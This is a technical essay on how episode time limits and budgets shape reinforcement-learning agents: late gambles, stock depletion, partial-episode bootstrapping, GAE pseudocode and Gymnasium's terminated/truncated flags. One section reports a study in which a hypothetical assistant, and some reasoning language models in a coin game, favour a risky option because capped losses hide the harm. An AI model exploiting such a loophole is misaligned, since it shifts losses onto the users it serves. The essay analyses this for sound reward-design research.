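Suppose an agent can take a gamble that brings an extra reward g now but ends the run with probability p. What it puts at risk is its remaining value, the return it can still expect after this step if nothing stops it early. The gamble pays if

g > p × remaining value.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step it stays upright, with no discounting. A lunge would earn it 3 extra points but has a 20% chance of causing a fall that ends the run. The lunge is worthwhile if 3 is more than 0.2 times the reward available after the current step, so that reward must be below 15. With 16 steps left, counting the current one, it is exactly 15 and the lunge breaks even. The lunge is therefore worthwhile only in the last 15 steps, whether the episode lasts 100 steps or 100,000.

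This assumes the robot gets only one chance to lunge. If it can lunge at every step, its remaining value is higher, because a fall now would also rule out later lunges. Backward induction gives a value of 4 with one step left, 7.2 with two and 9.8 with three. The value reaches 14.8 with six steps left and 15.8 with seven, so the robot should start lunging only when it has seven steps left.

Mild discounting has little effect on when the lunge is worthwhile. With γ = 0.99 and a single chance to lunge, the window grows from 15 steps to 17. But with γ = 0.9, the remaining value of a robot that earns 1 per step never exceeds 9, so the lunge is worthwhile at every step, even without a time limit. For this gamble, the switch happens at γ = 0.9375. If an agent gambles throughout the run, its discount factor is a more likely cause than the time limit.

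To gamble late, an agent also needs a clock or some other way to tell the time. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 1,000 steps, the earlier formula gives an agent that can't tell the time a value estimate of about 91 at every step. A fifth of that is about 18, far more than 3, so this agent never lunges.

The dive that Hopper makes just before its 300-step limit is such a gamble, and in the tests by Pardo and colleagues only the time-aware agent learned it. A dive is almost certain to end in a fall, so p is close to 1, and the inequality allows it only when the fall would cut off very few steps. The robot can still start the dive before the last step, because falling takes time. The simulator ends the episode when the robot drops below 0.7 metres, and if that takes ten steps, a dive that starts with ten steps left cuts off no steps.

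A penalty F for ending the run early adds to what the agent stands to lose, so the gamble is worthwhile only if g > p × (remaining value + F). Any F above 15 rules out the lunge even on the last step. The penalty wouldn't prevent Hopper's dive, because the episode ends before the robot hits the ground. A reward for finishing in a stable posture would work better. If the time limit is there only to make training convenient, it is better to carry the value estimate past the cut-off. With γ = 0.99, the robot's remaining value then stays at 99 up to the last step, and a 20% chance of losing it is never worth taking for 3 points.

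### Running down a stock before the end

The same reasoning applies to anything the agent could save for later, such as fish in the sea or charge in a battery. If nothing after step T counts, whatever is left at that point is worthless, so the agent should use it up by then. The resulting loss is certain, not a gamble, but it comes too late to count.

Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, illustrate this with a fishing model from 1973. The fish density x changes at the rate x(5 − x − u), where u is the fishing rate, capped at 5. The best plan for a fixed period first brings the density to the most profitable steady level and holds it there. In their example, that level is 2.75, with a fishing rate of 2.25. Near the end, the fishing rate jumps to 5. Calculating this last part with the same values shows that the density falls to about 1.68 in the final 0.23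 units of time. Net proceeds jump from 5.1 per unit of time to 14.8, then shrink with the stock, back to 5.1 when the period ends.

A longer fishing period does not make the final depletion longer. This pattern is called a "turnpike", after the American word for a toll road. On a long enough journey, it is best to drive to the fast road, stay on it for most of the way and leave it only near the destination. However long the journey, the time spent off the road stays within a fixed limit. The robot's 15-step window likewise does not grow with the length of the episode.

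When the end is artificial, planning only up to it can make a storage controller perform worse. *An optimal home energy management system for modulating heat pumps* (2020) simulates a house with solar panels, a battery and a heat pump, controlled by an optimisation program with perfect forecasts rather than a learned agent. When the program planned each day separately from midnight to midnight, the battery was always empty at midnight and couldn't cover demand before sunrise. The yearly profit was €360, with 2,022 comfort violations, compared with €595 and 79 violations for a single plan covering the whole year. When the program instead made a new 24-hour plan every six hours, the profit was €571, with 86 violations. Plans made in the evening included the next morning, so the program had a reason to keep charge in the battery overnight.

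The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning when a day is the natural training episode. *Reinforcement learning based demand charge minimization using energy storage* (2024) trains battery agents on single days. It acknowledges that ending the day with an empty battery is best for that day's bill but loses money overall if the agent sells electricity in the evening and buys it back at a higher price the next morning.

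A battery runs with no foreseen end, so ending the problem at midnight is a convenience and not part of the task. *How long is long enough?* (2024) recommends planning over a long enough horizon, carrying out only the start of the plan, then planning again. Another remedy is to give the leftover charge a value. *Optimal Hour-Ahead Bidding in the Real-Time Electricity Market with Battery Storage* (2014) describes a method that first solves the problem with leftover charge worth nothing, which gives a value for each charge level at the start of the period. The method then assigns those values to the charge left at the end and solves the problem again. In an informal trial, this stopped the policy from emptying the storage.

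A final reward removes the late change in behaviour only if it matches what the remaining stock would be worth if fishing continued. In a variant of the fishing model, Faulwasser and Grüne add a large reward for the stock left at the end. The best plan still departs from the steady level, but now it accepts worse results in the final stretch to build up the stock. In another variant, the final density has to be exactly 3, so the plan has to leave the best steady level of 3.64.

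### When the safe route is too slow

An agent with a lot to lose can still be right to take a risk if playing safe would probably make it miss the deadline. In Pardo and colleagues' Queue of Cars, the agent drives behind a slow line of cars and has to reach an exit nine slots ahead. At each step it can stay in the queue, with a 50% chance of moving forward one slot, or try to overtake, with an 80% chance of moving forward and a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

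Without discounting, the value of a position is the probability of reaching the exit from it. One slot away with one step left, overtaking succeeds with probability 0.80 and staying in the queue with 0.50. With two steps left, a driver who stays in the queue and fails to advance can still overtake on the last step:

- safe: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.90
- dangerous: 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.88

The safe action is better here because there is now time for a second attempt. The values for two slots away follow from these in the same way.

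| Slots from the exit | Steps left | Safe action first | Dangerous action first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.867 | 0.838 |

When the agent is two slots away with three steps left, it has a 78% chance of a full reward. It should still overtake, even though it has a lot to lose, because waiting also puts the reward at risk.

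In the table, overtaking adds 0.3 to the chance of moving up and takes 0.4 from the chance of staying in place unharmed. It is therefore the better choice when the current slot is worth less than three quarters of the next one, with both valued at one fewer step left. With plenty of time, both slots are worth nearly 1 and the agent should wait. As time runs short, the slot further back loses its value sooner, so overtaking can become the better choice.

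Carrying the calculation back to the start gives the point at which overtaking begins to pay for each distance:

| Slots from the exit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake with at most this many steps left | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 12 |

That is roughly four steps for every three slots. With a limit of 12 steps, the driver should overtake from the first move, but even then it reaches the exit only 40% of the time. With a limit of 30, it should start in the queue and overtake only if it falls far enough behind.

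Pardo and colleagues report that PPO learned to choose well as time ran down when it received the remaining time as an input. Standard PPO could base its choice only on its position, and it learned different poor strategies depending on the random seed.

With a collision penalty of c, overtaking can gain at most 0.3 − 0.1c over waiting, because it can add at most 0.3 of a full reward before the penalty. A penalty above 3 therefore makes overtaking worse than waiting at every distance and with any amount of time left. The agent will then miss the exit more often, so the designer has to decide whether such a penalty is desirable.

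Timed games with a winner produce the same pressure on the side that is behind. McMillen and Veloso (2007), in *Thresholded Rewards*, model robot soccer as a choice between three styles of play at every step:

| Play | Chance of scoring | Chance of conceding | Average change in goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
| Defensive | 1% | 2% | −0.01 |

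A win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, whatever the margin. A team that is one goal down with one step left has a 25% chance of a tie if it plays offensively and 5% if it plays balanced. Playing offensively risks conceding another goal, but losing by two counts the same as losing by one. If the team wanted the best average goal difference instead, it should always play balanced.

A team that is one goal up should play defensively, because this keeps the lead with a probability of 98%, compared with 95% for balanced play. The end of an episode can therefore make an agent more careful or more reckless, depending on the score. As time runs out, the team should also abandon balanced play at smaller goal differences.

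Over 120 steps, a team that always plays the balanced style wins 44.2% of its games and loses the same share. The best policy wins about 50% and loses 35%. McMillen and Veloso also generated 5,000 random versions of the game in which the team was less likely to score than its opponent under every style of play. Maximising the goal difference gave an average result of −0.07, while playing for the win gave 0.20. So a weaker team can win more often than it loses by choosing when to take risks. A designer who sees an agent taking risks late should check the reward for a pass mark or a win bonus, because either can cause this without any fault in the training.

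### When a cap limits the agent's losses

In the soccer game, a heavy defeat really is no worse than a narrow one. In other tasks, large losses do matter, but the agent doesn't bear them. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that can go bust. The agent has a budget b, which rises with every gain and falls with every loss. When the budget reaches zero, the run ends. A loss larger than the budget costs the agent only what it has, so it counts a true reward R as R̃ = max(−b, R). The value of its position at step t is then

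v_t(b) = E[R̃] + Σ P(b′ | b) · v_(t+1)(b′),

where the sum runs over the positive budgets b′ that the agent might have next.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the first term limited liability. It favours risk because the cap hides part of the downside. The second term, survival, favours caution because an agent that has gone bust earns nothing more. On the last step, the survival term is zero, so only limited liability remains. At this point, an agent that merely has little left to lose would choose the action with the best true average, but an agent with capped losses may not, because the cap distorts the averages it compares.

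The main example is an AI assistant that answers a user over several rounds. The reward is 10 for a satisfied user, 1 for a neutral one, −20 for a dissatisfied one and −100 for a very dissatisfied one. The user leaves when the running total reaches zero. Suppose the total is 10 with one round left.

| Assistant's choice | Possible results | True expected reward | Expected reward with losses capped at 10 |
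|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Neutral for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, but the assistant picks the extremely detailed one. That answer's 5% chance of −100 should lower the expected score by 5 points, but the cap reduces this to half a point. By the same calculation, the extremely detailed answer is the assistant's best choice in the last round whenever the running total is below 50.

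Their Theorem 3 gives a general condition. Call an action's upside its average reward when every bad outcome counts as zero. If the budget is small enough, the agent will pick the action with the largest upside over another action whenever its advantage in upside is at least

v_max · P(good outcome of the other action) − v_min · P(good outcome of the risky action) + b.

Here v_max and v_min are the highest and lowest values that any budget can have from the next step on. Both are zero after the last step, so the advantage only has to be at least b. An agent with almost no budget left in the last round will therefore always choose the largest upside. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the assistant's last round, the upsides are 9.5 and 9, so the theorem guarantees the extreme answer only for running totals up to 0.5, while the actual limit is 50.

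This kind of risk-taking can start long before the end. Jarne Ornia and colleagues compare the best policies for different horizons and find that an agent with a low budget still takes the risky action when the horizon is 100 rounds, but stops at some horizon between 100 and 200. The assistant example may help explain why. Asking for more detail adds only 1 point per round, so from a total of 10 it takes 11 rounds to get past 20, where one dissatisfied reaction no longer ends the conversation. Two extreme answers get there in two rounds, with a 90% chance of surviving both. Taking nine more rounds to avoid a 10% risk is worthwhile only if a long conversation follows. As a rough guide, the number of extra rounds needed before a safer action becomes best is proportional to the value at stake divided by the difference in survival probability.

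A larger penalty doesn't deter this kind of agent. If a very dissatisfied user counted as −1,000 instead of −100, an assistant with 10 points would still lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the designer can instead reward an alternative. They assume that the designer can attach rewards to outcomes but not to actions, and prove that a large enough bonus works if the alternative shares no outcomes with the action to be avoided. Asking for more detail meets this condition. In the last round, a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral user makes asking worth more than the extreme answer, which is worth 9 points. The bonus has to depend on the budget, as their proof allows. Otherwise asking would be worth more than 9 in every round, and even an assistant with a high total would never answer.

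The moderate answer doesn't meet the condition, because the extreme answer can also satisfy the user. A bonus for satisfied users would raise the value of the extreme answer slightly more than that of the moderate answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that without the option to ask, no change in the rewards can rule out the very bad outcome at low budgets. This conclusion is too strong. Although nobody would want such an assistant, a designer could reward it when users are dissatisfied, which happens only with the moderate answer.

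All of this depends on the cap. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer can subtract the full 100 points on the last step, so the true averages apply and the moderate answer is best. Before relying on a penalty, it is therefore worth checking that the agent's return includes the full amount. It will not if the program clips large rewards or the episode ends before the damage occurs.

### Whether language models make the same calculation

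Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried a simpler version on five language models. Each model starts with $1 and plays three rounds. In each round it chooses a silver coin, which pays $1 for certain, or a gold coin, which wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game stops if the model runs out of money. The gold coin is worth $0 on average, so silver is better unless the cap on losses matters.

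With three rounds, a player who never pays a debt does better by starting with gold. Backward induction gives an expected final sum of $6.88 for starting with gold and $6.50 for starting with silver. But if somebody else has to pay the debts and those payments are counted, the plan that starts with gold leaves $1.25 on average, while three silver coins leave $4. With ten rounds, silver is the right first choice even for a player who never pays a debt.

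Three of the models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, can reason at length before they answer. All three chose gold in the three-round game and silver in the ten-round game. When prompted to answer quickly, they chose silver in the three-round game too. The two models without such reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose silver in both games. The paper attributes the risk-taking to the ability to calculate.

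The evidence is thin, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues present it as an illustration without statistical weight. The model answers printed in the paper weaken it further. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, because it ignored the cap on losses when it valued the gold coin at 0 in the last round. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a "careful calculation" in the three-round game but didn't show one. The prompts also told the models to be rational and maximise expected returns, so the test shows that some models could find the loophole when asked to maximise, but not how they would treat a user's money without that instruction. All five models are from 2024 or 2025, and later ones are likely to calculate more reliably.

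### When the limit makes an agent idle or too cautious

An agent that can no longer succeed may stop trying, as in the Two-Goal Gridworld, where every move lost a point. In the Queue of Cars, moves carry no penalty. A driver nine slots from the exit with eight steps left will get no reward whatever it does, and no penalty if it collides. Its training gives it no reason to prefer the safe action, so it may overtake out of habit. The soccer team is in the same position when it is two goals down with one step left. McMillen and Veloso's program plays balanced in such cases only because that is its default. Even a small penalty for collisions would give a driver that can't reach the exit in time a reason to stay in the queue, so one is worth including even if some late overtaking is acceptable.

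A long horizon can make an agent too cautious. Even if the lunging robot had only a 1% chance of falling, under the inequality it should refuse 3 extra points until the last 300 steps. This is correct if survival is worth that much, but it may not have been for the Hopper with no clock and γ = 1, which stood still to collect its bonus. Such an agent's remaining value looks large at every step, so never risking a hop can seem better.

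Jarne Ornia and colleagues find a similar effect at low budgets. Their Theorems 1 and 2 state when an agent will choose the action most likely to keep it going, regardless of reward. They argue informally that on a long enough horizon, even a tiny gain in safety is enough to make the agent choose that action. The value of surviving grows with the number of rounds left, while the benefit of one good answer stays the same. In a long conversation, the assistant with 10 points therefore keeps asking for more detail, which earns 1 point per round, when a moderate answer would earn 7 on average. Users may well find this as unhelpful as a reckless answer. Lengthening the horizon to reduce late risk-taking can therefore make the agent too cautious.

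A larger budget avoids both. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget picks the action with the best true average at every step. A budget equal to the largest possible reward or loss times the number of rounds left is always enough. For the assistant, that is 1,000 points with ten rounds left and 100 with one.

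## Carrying value estimates past the cut-off

Partial-episode bootstrapping is suitable when the time limit is only a training convenience. The agent doesn't see the limit, and the training program fills in an estimate of the reward the agent would have earned after the cut-off. Giving the agent a clock would be wrong in this case, because the agent would learn to plan for an ending that won't exist after training.

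The rule follows from splitting the unlimited return at step T. The rewards up to T form the time-limited return, and the rewards after T form another unlimited return that starts T − t steps later:

G_t = G_(t:T) + γ^(T−t) G_T.

Nobody observes G_T, because the environment resets at step T. But the program knows the last state, S_T, and in a Markov decision process the average return from there depends on nothing else. That average is v(S_T), so

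v(s) = E[G_(t:T) + γ^(T−t) v(S_T) | S_t = s].

The formula holds for any T, so the length of the practice episodes has no effect on the value the agent should learn. For the upright robot that earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99, the rewards before the cut-off and the discounted value after it add up to 100 both with ten steps left (9.6 + 90.4) and with one step left (1 + 99).

With one step left, the formula is the ordinary bootstrapped update. The target at a cut-off is therefore r + γv(s′), as it is after any other step except a termination, where the target is r alone.

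Suppose the last step before a cut-off earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state with an estimated value of 80. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.2. If the program treats the cut-off as a termination, the target is 1. If the state where the step began also has an estimate of 80 and the learning rate is 0.1, its new estimate is 80.02 in the first case and 72.1 in the second. The second update removes about a tenth of the state's estimated value even though nothing went wrong there, and the lower estimate then reduces the target for the state before it.

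Pardo and colleagues point out that the rule applies to any ending that isn't part of the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* applies it to emergency stops with a penalty of 1. Treating such a stop as a termination gives a target of −1, while treating it as a truncation, with the same next-state estimate of 80, gives 78.2. The agent is then penalized one point for being stopped, but the target still includes the value of future rewards.

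When the limit is part of the task, bootstrapping past it does harm. In the Last Moment problem, it gives the trap a value of −100, so jumping in is worth 1 − 99 = −98 and the agent never jumps. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), legged robots earned their task reward only at the end of a six-second episode, and both the policy and the value estimate received the remaining time as an input. The researchers removed the bootstrapping from their version of PPO, and training became more stable.

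### The change in generalised advantage estimation

PPO usually looks further ahead than one step. It judges an action by its advantage, which is how much better things went than the value estimate predicted. The surprise at a single step is

δ_t = r_t + γv(s_(t+1)) − v(s_t),

where r_t is the reward for the action at step t. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up this surprise and the later ones, giving each later surprise less weight:

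A_t = δ_t + γλA_(t+1).

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the immediate surprise counts, and at 1, the sum uses all the recorded rewards.

A batch of training data often contains pieces of several episodes, one after another. At each ending the program has to decide whether any value follows the step, and it has to stop the sum from running on into the next episode. Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, a library of fast routines for such calculations, handles the two separately. In pseudocode:

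```
A = 0
for t = last step of the batch, back to the first:
    next_value = 0 if terminated[t] else v(next_state[t])
    surprise   = reward[t] + γ * next_value - v(state[t])
    carry      = 0 if terminated[t] or truncated[t] else 1
    A          = surprise + γ * λ * carry * A
    advantage[t]    = A
    value_target[t] = A + v(state[t])
```

A program without partial-episode bootstrapping sets next_value to 0 at cut-offs too, and the method only requires changing that. If the batch stops in the middle of an episode, neither flag is set, and the last surprise already includes the estimate for the state that follows.

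The entry next_state[t] must be the state the action led to, before the reset. Zehnder warns that the next state stored in the batch belongs to the following episode, so the program must supply the right one separately. In the earlier example, where the estimates before and after the last step are both 80, the correct surprise is 0.2. If the program uses the first state of the next episode, and that state's estimate is 60, the surprise is −19.6. If it treats the cut-off as a termination, the surprise is −79.

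GAE also spreads the error over earlier steps. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, treating the cut-off as a termination lowers the advantage by 79 points on the last step, 43 points ten steps earlier and nearly 4 points fifty steps earlier. PPO then makes dozens of actions less likely even though nothing was wrong with them.

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked at several existing programs and found that they often avoided the problem by assuming that episodes never time out, or do so only on the last step of a batch. That assumption fails when thousands of simulated robots train at once. Each of their four-legged robots took 24 steps per batch, while an episode could last 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps, so most cut-offs came before the last step of a batch.

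### What the experiments found

In the method's best-known result, Pardo and colleagues trained a Hopper agent on episodes of only 200 steps. With partial-episode bootstrapping, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time and 5,000 times the length of any training episode.

Pardo and colleagues made a more systematic comparison on Hopper and Walker2d, using a training limit of 300 steps, γ = 0.99 and ten random seeds. Test runs could last up to a million steps. PPO with bootstrapping did significantly better than standard PPO trained with a limit of either 300 or 1,000 steps.

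The score in these tests was the discounted sum of rewards, which barely measures endurance. With γ = 0.99 and a steady reward, the first 300 steps contribute 95% of the score, so a robot that hopped well and then dived at step 300 would lose only 5%. A large gap in this score must therefore come mostly from better movement early in the run. Hopper's million-step run is better evidence that the policy keeps working past the time limit.

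The third task, the Infinite Cube Pusher, has no natural ending. The agent controls a ball that pushes a cube to a target. Each time the cube reaches the target, the agent earns 1 point and the target moves to a new random place. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, which was usually enough to reach one target. Test episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the score was the number of targets reached. The bootstrapping agent reached far more targets, probably because an agent trained without bootstrapping gets no credit for a push still under way at step 50 or for being well placed to reach the next target.

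Rudin and colleagues later tested the correction on walking robots by training with and without it, on flat and on rough ground. Learning succeeded both ways, but the correction greatly reduced the error of the value estimates and raised the total reward by about 10% to 20%. A fall shows in a robot's posture before it happens, so the value estimate can learn to account for it. But the robots had no clock, so nothing in the state showed that a time-out was near.

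This result bears on the earlier disagreement about 1,000-step limits, where the study of more than 250,000 training runs found no difference and *Learning to Locomote* found a significant one. The study that found no difference also used algorithms that, like PPO, learn only from fresh experience, so the choice of algorithm can't fully explain the disagreement. The robot and its task probably matter too.

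### Old experience in a replay buffer

Many other algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from each one repeatedly. Zhang and Sutton had shown in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* (2017) that a large buffer can badly slow learning. Pardo and colleagues repeated one of their tests, in which an agent crosses a grid from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The agent loses 1 point per step, moves at random 10% of the time, and has a limit of 200 steps. Over 30 seeds, standard Q-learning got worse quickly as the buffer grew. When the agent bootstrapped at the cut-offs, it learned much faster, and the buffer's size made almost no difference.

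Pardo and colleagues argue that stored time-outs become misleading because the places where time-outs happen change as the agent improves. Suppose the clock runs out in a cell 40 moves from the goal. Without discounting, the correct value there is −40. (The paper's text describes the test as undiscounted, but a caption gives γ = 0.99, which would make the value −33.) A program that treats the time-out as a termination sets the target to −1, so whichever move came last looks far better than a move towards the goal. A small buffer soon discards these time-outs, while a large one keeps supplying them long after the agent has learned to finish in time. Bootstrapping treats a time-out as an ordinary step, so the stored record doesn't go out of date in this way.

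The program should therefore store the state before the reset rather than a value estimate for it. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) give two reasons in *Bridging the Gap*. First, the value estimate keeps changing after the program stores a number. Second, soft actor-critic has to evaluate actions that the current policy would take, and an old number reflects an old policy. PPO largely avoids this problem because it soon discards each batch and collects a new one with the current policy.

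Sabatini and colleagues had to change their simulator because it normally returned only the state after the reset. Their version of soft actor-critic then matched or beat PPO on seven walking robots. They also changed the algorithm's early exploration, its limits on movement and the number of steps in its returns, and didn't test the time-out correction alone, so its share of the improvement is unknown. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this correction, bootstrapping at time limits but not at true terminal states, as standard practice for algorithms of this kind.

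### When the estimate at the cut-off is wrong

Partial-episode bootstrapping replaces the missing rewards with a prediction, so its accuracy depends on how accurate that prediction is. Early in training, v(S_T) may be close to random. With γ = 0.99, an error of 20 points at the cut-off adds an error of 18 points to a state ten steps earlier, but less than 1 point to a state 300 steps earlier. Short episodes therefore depend much more on the estimate than long ones.

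Terminations normally correct such errors, because the update target at a termination contains no estimate. The cube-pushing task has no terminations, so every update relies on another estimate, and only the real rewards and the discount factor move the values towards the right level. With γ = 1 there would be no right level, because the sum of rewards over an endless run has no limit.

The agent may also never visit the states that come after the limit. A Hopper trained in 200-step episodes can keep hopping for a million steps because the motion repeats, so its postures at step 5,000 are much like those at step 150. But a robot that always starts in the same place, 400 steps from the first staircase, will never reach the stairs in 200-step episodes, so its value estimate at the cut-off reflects only the flat ground it has seen. Slow changes such as a draining battery or an overheating motor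 cause the same problem.

Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from widely varied states, so that some begin near the stairs or with a low battery. They also suggest using the cut-off deliberately in training where episodes start near the goal and then gradually further away. An episode can stop as soon as the agent enters a region it knows well, because the value estimate there is already good. Running the trained agent for many times the length of a training episode helps check whether the estimates hold beyond the limit.

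Predictions can be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic, as Wang and colleagues found with their correction for timed-out recordings of robot arms. Their values run from −1 for a completed task to 1 for one the robot will never complete, and a state k steps before success gets 1 − 2γ^k. With γ = 0.99, that is −0.64 at 20 steps. The correction also gives −0.64 to a similar state in a timed-out recording, instead of the default of 1.

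They tested this on picking up a bowl, fitting a square nut onto a peg and folding a cloth, with time-outs at 250, 200 and 300 steps. The method was the best of those tested at recognising when success was within reach. For the cloth, where the human operator often fumbled and tried again, it scored more than twice as high as the next best method. But it was consistently the worst at recognising that a timed-out attempt was far from success, because a hopeless state can look much like a promising one. It also worked less well for the nut. The robot's policy never recovered after dropping it, so many of those time-outs really were failures and there was less pessimism to correct.

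Methods that learn from complete returns have no value estimate to add at the cut-off. For example, REINFORCE adjusts a policy directly from each episode's total reward. Training language models on whole attempts often raises the same problem. One solution is to train a value estimate just for the cut-offs. Another is the extended step limit described earlier, which lets training episodes run until the rewards left out are negligible. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* uses this extension to train a value network on complete returns before PPO begins, when there is no usable estimate yet. Across 15 simulated tasks, the extension reduced the total number of steps needed to reach a target score by 10.4%. It only works if the environment can keep running, so it can't be used on recordings that have already ended.

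### What happens to the late risks

Carrying the value estimate past the cut-off keeps the lunging robot's remaining value at 99, so a 20% chance of a fall is never worth 3 extra points. This is true even if the robot can work out the time from, say, the distance it has run, because the time no longer affects how much it would lose by falling.

The estimate doesn't have to be accurate to have this effect, because any value above about 15 at the cut-off makes the lunge a bad choice. But if the program wrongly treats the cut-off as a termination, a short limit can lead a robot without a clock to choose the lunge at every step. By the earlier formula for such a robot, this happens with limits of 18 steps or fewer, because its estimate then stays below 16 throughout the episode.

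The protection also depends on the remaining value being positive. In *AGILE*, a system for training humanoid robots, Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot whose expected return is negative does better by falling. If its expected reward is −0.5 per step, the value of carrying on is −50, while a fall ends the episode at 0. Falling would still be better with a penalty of 20. AGILE therefore bootstraps at terminations as well, then subtracts 5 for a bad ending, adds 5 for a good one and adds nothing for a time-out. In this example, the target for a fall is −0.5 − 49.5 − 5 = −55, which is worse than the −50 for carrying on.

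Zhao and colleagues say that the 5 points grow to an effective 500 when γ = 0.99. That is the extreme case, in which the network gives a fallen robot the same value as one that is about to fall again at every step. If it gives a fallen robot the same value as an upright one, a fall loses only 5 points, and the lunge would be worthwhile again because it would gain 3 points for an average loss of 1. AGILE rescales all rewards before applying the offset, so anyone who copies the rule without the rescaling should first check how large the offset is compared with the rewards.

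Bootstrapping at the cut-off removes the incentive to take extra risks late in an episode, but small risks can still be worth taking at any step because of the discount factor. With 99 points at stake, a lunge that earns 3 extra points is worthwhile if the chance of falling is below about 3%, whether at step 10 or step 990. A robot that lunges at every step with a 2% chance of falling has a value of 134, compared with 100 for one that never lunges, yet it falls after 50 steps on average. Raising γ to 0.999 would lower the acceptable risk to 0.3%, but it would also make the value estimate harder to learn, and a longer effective horizon has safety problems of its own.

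## Recording why an episode ended

Either remedy requires information about why each episode ended. The robot's posture and reward at step 1,000 don't show whether the task is over or something outside it stopped the run, so the environment has to report the reason. For years, the most common interface reported it in a place that most programmers never checked.

### From one flag to two

In Gym, the library that Gymnasium replaced, a program advanced the environment by calling the step function, which returned the new observation, the reward, a true-or-false flag named done, and a dictionary of extra information. The done flag meant only that the environment needed a reset, and the reason was stored in the dictionary under the key TimeLimit.truncated.

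The Farama Foundation found that many programs never read this key and treated every ending as a termination. In July 2022, it checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network). Only the tutorial for Google's TensorFlow Agents handled both kinds of ending correctly. Google had noticed the problem and designed its own interface, which returns a discount factor instead of `done`.

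From version 0.26, Gym's step function returned two separate flags, `terminated` and `truncated`. The maintainers rejected some developers' suggestion to keep `done` and hide the extra information inside it, because old programs would have kept running with the same error. A program written for the old interface crashes when it receives five values instead of four, so its author has to look at it. The maintainers also rejected Google's solution, partly because Gym describes only environments and leaves discounting to the algorithm.

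The main loop of a program needs both flags, since either one means it is time to reset. The value target needs only one of them. In Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide*, the new line is

target = reward + (1 − terminated) × γ × next_value,

where the old one had done in place of terminated. A hurried conversion can bring the old error back. If a programmer defines done as "terminated or truncated" and leaves the old target line alone, the program runs without complaint and is as wrong as before.

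Both flags can be true on the same step. In a sample environment from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one line sets `terminated` if the battery is empty and another sets `truncated` if the step count has reached its maximum. If the battery runs out on the last permitted step, nothing more can follow, so the target is that step's reward alone.

Gymnasium's documentation counts a time limit that is part of the task as a termination, but the library's standard add-on for time limits always reports a truncation. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps, where reporting the finish as a truncation makes the car drive more cautiously than it needs to. The designer of a timed match should therefore have the environment itself count the steps and report a termination when time is up.

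The choice of what counts as an ending can matter a great deal, but results with 1,000-step limits are too mixed to support, as a general rule, the claim in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) that the distinction between the two endings is the most consequential implementation detail. In some Atari games the player has several lives, and *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) shows that ending the episode at each lost life can change an agent's performance considerably. Two popular libraries do this by default and two others do not, so researchers comparing algorithms on the same game may unknowingly be using different tasks.

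### Keeping the last state

The state before the reset, which bootstrapping at a cut-off requires, is easy to lose when many copies of an environment run at once and reset themselves. Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, describes three settings in Gymnasium:

- Next-step, the default: the program receives the final state as usual, and the following call resets the environment.
- Same-step: the environment resets within the same call. The observation that comes back already belongs to the next episode, and the final one is in the dictionary under final_obs.
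- Disabled: the environment waits until the program resets it.

With same-step resets, the observation returned when an episode ends is the first state of the next episode. A program that uses it as the successor state makes the mistake described earlier, and assigns the value of a fresh start to a robot that was toppling when time ran out.

With next-step resets, the extra call produces a false transition from the end of one episode to the start of the next, which the program has to discard. Otherwise, if a fresh start is worth 100 and γ = 0.99, a robot lying on the ground seems to be worth 99. The target for the fall is still correct, because it includes no next value. But neural networks tend to give similar values to similar postures, so the error probably also raises the estimate for a robot about to fall.

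Code written for one setting doesn't work with another, because the number of calls per episode differs. Towers also points out that several add-ons that rescale observations don't support same-step resets in Gymnasium 1.1, because they would leave the final observation in its original units. A homemade add-on can easily have the same fault. A network trained on inputs near 1 might then receive a raw value of 500 at every cut-off, making its estimate there meaningless.

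Newer libraries have the same safeguards. *Jaxnasium* (2026) returns both flags and stores the final observation separately whenever an environment resets itself. According to the paper, Gymnax, an older library of the same kind, has also had separate flags since version 1.0.

### The edge of a batch

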